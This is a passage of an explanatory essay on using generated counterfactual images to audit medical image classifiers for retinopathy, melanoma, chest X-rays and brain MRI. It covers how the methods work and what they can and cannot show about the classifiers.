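1. An encoder network compresses the image into a code, a much shorter list of numbers.
2. The program shifts the code a little in some direction.
3. The generator decodes the shifted code into a new image, and the classifier labels it. If the label is unchanged, the program shifts the code further.
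4. A person compares the new image with the old one. The fairest comparison is with a decoded copy of the unshifted code, because encoding and decoding can lose detail by themselves.

In the laboratory example, the encoder could keep only a, so the patient at (4, 4) gets the code 4. The decoder turns any code z into the patient (z, 8 − z). Lowering the code to just below 1 produces a realistic patient with a negative result.

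The code must preserve whatever the classifier uses, so *DiffEx* (Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues, 2025) adds the classifier's score to the code and penalises the generator if the classifier gives the decoded image different probabilities from the original. It then learns several directions, each meant to have a similar effect on every image and a different effect from the other directions. It keeps those that change the classifier's score most.

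One test of the method used microscope images of breast cancer cells, some of which had been treated with latrunculin B, a drug that disrupts the protein actin. Three directions turned images of untreated cells into images of treated ones. One removed the cytoplasm and most of the cells, another removed the cytoplasm but kept the nuclei, and a third moved the nuclei closer together and dimmed the red channel, which marks actin. These changes match known effects of the drug.

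Bourou and colleagues also found that the classifiers remained accurate on decoded images, which they take as a sign that the images contain no adversarial artefacts. This inference is weak because training rewards the generator for reproducing the classifier's probabilities, and an invisible pattern could do that as well as a visible feature.

### Why a realistic image can still hide the change

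An adversarial example looks just like the real image it came from, so requiring realism alone does not exclude it. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*. Their classifier detected damage caused by diabetes, called diabetic retinopathy, in photographs of the retina.

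Their generator was a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. To make a counterfactual, the program adds noise to a patient's photograph until it is halfway to pure static, then removes the noise in small steps. At each step, the diffusion model makes the image look more like a real retina, the classifier's gradient moves it towards the target class, and a penalty keeps it close to the original photograph.

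When an ordinary classifier supplied the gradient for turning an image of a healthy retina into a diseased one, the resulting lesions were often hardly noticeable. An adversarially trained classifier produced clear, realistic lesions because small, invisible changes are less likely to alter its prediction. But it was less accurate than the ordinary classifier (90.0% compared with 92.4%), and the gap was larger when the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes were averaged (74.4% compared with 80.7%).

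Ilanchezian and colleagues combined the two classifiers by following the adversarially trained one's gradient, but limiting how far its direction could deviate from the ordinary one's. This produced visible lesions, but the images only partly explain the ordinary classifier because they also depend on the adversarially trained one.

With a strong penalty, the program added a few small lesions when introducing disease but left traces of existing lesions when removing it. With a weak penalty, it removed the lesions completely but also altered the blood vessels. The smallest realistic change therefore depends on the strength of the penalty, just as the closest boundary point for laboratory values depends on the units.

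### Whether experts can recognise the generated images

Ilanchezian and colleagues tested realism by showing six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers sets of three retinal images, two real and one generated, for up to 20 seconds per set. The participants picked out the generated image 36.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever they did not recognise the generated image, they recognised about 4% of the generated images, or at most about 12% given the study's margin of error. By contrast, ophthalmologists spotted 90.4% of the images made with an older method that used no diffusion model.

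Readers spotted generated images of healthy eyes more easily than those of diseased eyes. The researchers suggest that the diffusion model smooths the retina as it removes lesions and sometimes leaves traces of them. Experts also did better than chance at spotting generated optical coherence tomography images, which show the retina in cross-section.

In a second test, five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 generated photographs as healthy or as having retinopathy serious enough for a referral, to check whether the changes made medical sense. Their answers matched the label on 81% of the real images and the intended class on 78% of the generated ones. This is good evidence that the generator can produce recognisable disease. But the researchers had chosen generated images that more than five participants in the first test had mistaken for real ones, so typical images might do worse. With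 so few readings, real and generated images could also differ substantially.

Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, worked in the opposite direction, erasing abnormalities from mammograms. They trained a diffusion model only on mammograms of healthy breasts, then used it to fill in the box that a radiologist had drawn around each abnormality, leaving the rest of the image unchanged.

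A radiologist with more than 35 years of experience rated 70 of these images and 30 real healthy mammograms without knowing which were which. Both groups mostly scored 2 or 3 out of 5 for realism, with the generated images slightly lower. Both mostly scored 3 or 4 for how healthy the tissue in the box looked, and the real images again scored slightly higher. The low realism scores for real mammograms make the test less informative. The radiologist noted poor contrast and missing tissue in the original dataset, which may make flaws in the generated images harder to notice.

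Six radiologists then rated another 100 generated images. Each rated 40, so every image received two or three ratings. The radiologists found images with small erased areas more convincing than those with large ones, and they gave the best ratings to images of the densest breasts. This part included no real mammograms, so it cannot show how the generated images compare with real ones.

Neither test involved a decision boundary, because the generator does not use a classifier. When Garcia and colleagues added the images to the training data, four classifiers detected 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points more of the abnormal mammograms at a fixed specificity of 80%. The researchers chose not to compare a classifier's outputs before and after erasing an abnormality, because they thought the result would be hard to interpret. The comparison could still be useful, because a classifier that kept labeling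 an image "abnormal" after a convincing erasure might be relying on something outside the erased box.

Such reader studies show that images look real and that doctors recognise the disease in them. To learn what a classifier relies on, experts have to describe how images on opposite sides of its decision boundary differ.

### What dermatologists saw in the counterfactuals

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, generated such images for five classifiers that separate melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two classifiers came from smartphone apps for consumers, two came from academic research, and one was modeled on the winner of a public competition. For each classifier, the team trained one generator on ordinary photographs and another on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through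 a magnifying instrument placed on the skin.

From each original image, the generator made one version that the classifier classified as benign and another that it classified as malignant. Comparing these two with each other, instead of with the original, keeps some of the generator's faults from appearing as differences. For example, if the generator blurs every image, both versions are blurred. The team also modified an existing training method so that the generator would change a feature only if the change moved the classifier's score in the intended direction.

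The researchers discarded pairs with visible artefacts and pairs whose images fell on the same side of the classifier's threshold. Two dermatologists then examined the rest independently, in random order and without knowing which version was which. For each pair, they chose the image more likely to be a melanoma and listed the features that differed. Together they examined thousands of images.

Darker pigmentation in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, appearing in most pairs. It almost always counted towards melanoma, as it does for dermatologists. The exception was a classifier trained only on ordinary photographs, when the team tested it on dermoscopic images. In dermoscopic images, three classifiers also used irregular pigment networks, another recognised sign of melanoma. But the dermatologists found that some predictions depended on the texture of the surrounding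 skin and on the photograph's colour balance, which a different camera or lighting could alter without any change in the patient.

None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on a third collection, which included more varied skin tones and rarer diseases and was not used to train any of them. This might be partly because they relied on background skin and colour, but the counterfactuals do not establish that.

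The frequency of a difference is only a rough guide to its importance. DeGrave and colleagues point out that the frequency also depends on how many lesions have the feature, how easily dermatologists notice it and what the generator tends to produce. A subtle change that moves the score a lot could therefore appear low on the list.

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2024) applied a related method to photographs of the retina and the outside of the eye, and to chest X-rays. Its generator, StylEx, searches for separate visual attributes that affect the classifier, so experts can consider one change at a time. The classifiers predicted patients' demographic characteristics as well as medical conditions. A panel with technical, medical and social expertise then proposed explanations for each attribute, including how the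 images might have been collected. Google Research contrasts this method with heatmaps, which mark the important part of an image but often do not show what about it matters. For example, a heatmap over a lesion would look much the same whether the classifier used the lesion's colour or its texture.

The method produces hypotheses for further research. Dermatologists can say that background skin differs between two images, but they have no independent record of what the classifier uses. Testing whether counterfactuals reveal this requires a classifier whose fault is already known.

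### Tests with a planted shortcut

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with a generator called RadCF in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*. The shortcut involved the direction the X-rays travel through the chest. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, so the rays pass from back to front, while those too ill to stand are often imaged from front to back. People with a large effusion (a build-up of fluid around the lungs) are less mobile, so a classifier could learn to associate the front-to-back view with effusion.

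The team trained ten effusion classifiers on data in which this association ranged from absent to very strong. For each X-ray, RadCF finds a code that reproduces the image when combined with the actual view and the patient's age, sex and effusion status. It then changes the view and decodes the image again with everything else fixed. A classifier that detects only fluid should give the same answer before and after the change.

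The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% without the planted association to 47% when it was strongest. On unaltered X-rays, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers. Some classifiers may therefore have been noticeably worse than others, but an ordinary performance figure would not have shown that the view was the problem.

The method exposed the shortcut, but even the classifier without a planted shortcut changed its answer 11% of the time, perhaps because some patients were near its boundary, or because RadCF altered the fluid along with the view. In a separate check, another classifier agreed with the patient's original effusion status in only 72.6% of the images in which RadCF had changed the view, though some of the disagreements may be that classifier's own errors. A hospital that found a change rate of 20% would therefore need a comparison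 classifier to know whether this was high.

The rise from 11% to 47% is more convincing than either figure alone. If RadCF edited the images the same way for every classifier, its faults would affect all ten, and only the classifiers' training would explain the increase.

Xing and colleagues also added X-rays with altered views to the training data. At the strongest association, this reduced the change rate from 59.3% to 11.5%. But the improvement may be partly specific to RadCF, because its images seem to have been used for both training and testing. The classifier could have learned to ignore the way RadCF renders a different view while remaining sensitive to the real difference. Testing it on real X-rays in which view and effusion were unrelated would show whether this happened.

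The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes another test with a known answer. Two networks added or removed disease patterns in brain MRI scans to raise or lower a classifier's confidence. These patterns correlated strongly with the true ones.

RadCF changes one named feature and checks the classifier's answer, so someone has to suspect the shortcut in advance. DeGrave and colleagues' method is better for finding unexpected faults because dermatologists could report any difference they noticed. The two methods would work well together, with an open-ended review used to identify a possible fault and a targeted change used to test it.

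### Changes that come from the generator

A generator learns which features occur together in its training images, and it may change several of them at once. This can mislead, as in the laboratory example, where the decoder raised b by 3 when moving the patient from (4, 4) to (1, 7). A high b counts towards a positive result, because b has a weight of +0.6, but someone comparing the two patients might conclude the opposite. The rise in b made up half of the visible difference between them and increased the score by 1.8. The classifier's answer changed only because lowering a reduced the score by 2.4.

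Min, You and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* that real generators do something similar. They used several programs to try to change only the disease in chest X-rays, then used other networks to estimate the patient's race and age from the edited images. The table shows how well those estimates matched the patients' records. For race, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

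| Images | Race (area under the ROC curve) | Age (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 0.996 | 0.89 |
| RadEdit | 0.803 | 0.48 |
| BiomedJourney | 0.791 | 0.64 |
| InstructX2X, without restricting the area | 0.962 | 0.82 |
| InstructX2X | 0.977 | 0.83 |

Two older programs, RadEdit and BiomedJourney, lost much of the information about race and age. They may have changed how old the patient looked, or only blurred the details that the age network needs. Either way, someone studying the images could attribute a difference to the disease classifier when the generator caused it.

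Min and colleagues' program, InstructX2X, preserves this information much better. It limits changes to the part of the chest where the disease usually appears, but it had most of its advantage over the older programs even without that limit. The limit is also a drawback when auditing a classifier, because it would prevent a generator from revealing a shortcut that affects the whole image, such as colour balance or the direction of the X-rays.

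Generators can also produce less realistic images near the boundary. In *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*, Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues (2024) trained generators to produce images of digits and clothing that were ambiguous to a classifier. When they kept only the images near the boundary, the average Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how unrealistic images are, rose by 250 points. They discarded 86% of the images, and the measure tends to rise with smaller samples, but that is unlikely to explain such a large increase. Many counterfactual methods avoid this problem by moving well past the boundary, where the image clearly belongs to the other class. The resulting image shows what the classifier treats as disease, but not where its decision changes.

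We can find which of the generator's changes caused the classifier's answer by undoing each one in turn. Restoring the original b gives (1, 4), with a score of −1.8, which is still negative. Restoring a instead gives (4, 7), with a score of 2.4, which is positive again. The lower a therefore caused the negative result. But neither of these patients is realistic, because their values do not add up to 8, so the test finds the cause only by using the kind of input the generator was meant to avoid.

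### Building counterfactuals from the classifier alone

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that generative methods explain one black box with another. Their method uses no generator. It starts from an image that the classifier calls healthy and looks for a small change that makes the classifier call it diseased:

1. The program finds the most similar image that the classifier already calls diseased.
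2. It identifies a small set of pixels in that image that is enough for the classifier's answer. To do this, it covers different parts of the image and checks which of them the answer depends on.
3. It marks a rectangle at the same position in the healthy image and moves the pixels inside it, step by step, towards the values found in the diseased image.
4. If the answer does not change, it tries a larger rectangle. When the answer changes, it smooths the edges of the altered area.

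Kelly and colleagues tested this on 560 brain MRI slices and 277 images of skin lesions. The better version of their method changed the classifier's answer for 85% of the brain images and 67% of the skin images while staying within a chosen limit on visual difference. They compared it with a diffusion model and with *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022), which translates images from one class into the other. Both often had to alter the image much more to change the answer. GANterfactual's images were also far more similar to one another than the originals were, which suggests that it had learned to apply one standard transformation to every patient. However, Kelly and colleagues trained both competitors with default settings, and careful tuning might have improved them.

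Their method removes one source of confusion, because the changes are not generated by a network trained on other images. But the rectangle, its position, the choice of similar image and the smoothing all affect the result, and the classifier may react to an unnatural patch rather than to anything resembling a tumour. The measure of success cannot rule this out, because it requires only that the classifier's answer changes and the image stays close to the original. An ordinary adversarial example would meet both requirements even better.

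Kelly and colleagues reply that an audit does not need clinical realism, because an auditor wants to find cases where a small change with no medical meaning makes the classifier report a disease. This is a good argument for using the method to look for fragile predictions, but a weaker one for using it to learn which clinical signs the classifier relies on. The team has not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

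### Using one network as both classifier and generator

In *Conditional Diffusion Models Are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*, Favero, Saremi and colleagues (2025) use the diffusion model itself as the classifier, so they don't need two separate networks. The model learns to remove noise from an image, given the image's class. To classify a new X-ray, the program adds noise to it and has the model restore it twice, once as a healthy chest and once as a chest with an effusion. The class with the more accurate restoration gets a vote. The program repeats this 501 times at different noise levels and chooses the class with more votes.

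The same model produces the counterfactual. The program adds a moderate amount of noise to the X-ray of a patient with an effusion, then restores it as a healthy chest. In Favero and colleagues' example, this weakened the signs of disease in the lungs.

This reply deals with the objection more directly than the others because the generator and classifier now share the same learned associations. If the model associates effusion with an older-looking chest, that association can affect both the picture and the diagnosis. However, when drawing a counterfactual, but not when classifying, the program exaggerates the difference between restoring the image with a class label and without one. The picture can therefore make a feature look more important than it was to the diagnosis.

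The method also explains only its own classifications, so a hospital that already uses an ordinary classifier would have to replace it, possibly with a less accurate one. On chest X-rays, the diffusion models were between 84.5% and 86.1% accurate, compared with 91.6% for the best ordinary network. The difference was smaller on skin lesions, where the best diffusion model reached 94.8% and the best ordinary network 95.9%. Classifying one image took 3.7 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, which is acceptable for most clinics but slow for large archives. Favero and colleagues did not test the counterfactuals with expert readers.

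For an existing classifier, simple changes to real images can sometimes replace the generator. An auditor who suspects that a skin classifier depends on colour balance can shift the colours of real photographs by a fixed amount and run the classifier again. This avoids any biases the generator learned, and a photograph with slightly warmer colours is still realistic. The method works for colour and brightness, but a simple formula can't redraw the texture of skin or change the view of a chest X-ray.

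### Changes that are not signs or causes of disease

Even if a counterfactual is realistic and every change in it affects the classifier, it still describes only the classifier, which learned from associations in its training data. Some of those associations come from how people collected the images. In Xing and colleagues' example, changing the view from front-to-back to back-to-front can turn a prediction of "effusion" into "no effusion", although standing a patient up for a back-to-front X-ray does not remove the fluid. The illness affected the choice of view, and the classifier learned to predict the illness from the view.

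RadCF is designed to respect such relationships by specifying which variables influence which. But it assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both the image and the variables being changed, which the RadCF paper acknowledges is probably false for real patients. If sicker patients more often have tubes and wires on their chests, and the data do not record this, the generator may add or remove tubes when it is used to change the disease. The review *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* also notes that Lang and colleagues' method is not designed to infer causes.

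A feature can also be a sign of a disease without causing it. Dark, uneven pigment is a sign of melanoma, but lightening it with make-up would not treat the cancer, even if the classifier then labelled the lesion benign. A counterfactual should therefore not be taken as a picture of how a patient would look after treatment. It shows a change that is enough to alter the classifier's output, and a real recovery might look quite different.

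A feature that never changes in a set of counterfactuals is even harder to interpret. If irregular borders never change, the classifier may ignore them, the generator may be unable to draw them, or changing the colour may have been an easier way to reach the other class. Irregular borders could still matter to a doctor in any of these cases.

Golland's hippocampus study shows how much work remains after researchers use a classifier to identify a possible medical difference. To find out whether the shape of the "head" is a sign of schizophrenia, they would have to measure it in new patients and controls without using the classifier. To find out whether the change comes before the illness or results from it or its treatment, they would have to scan people before they became ill and follow them for years.
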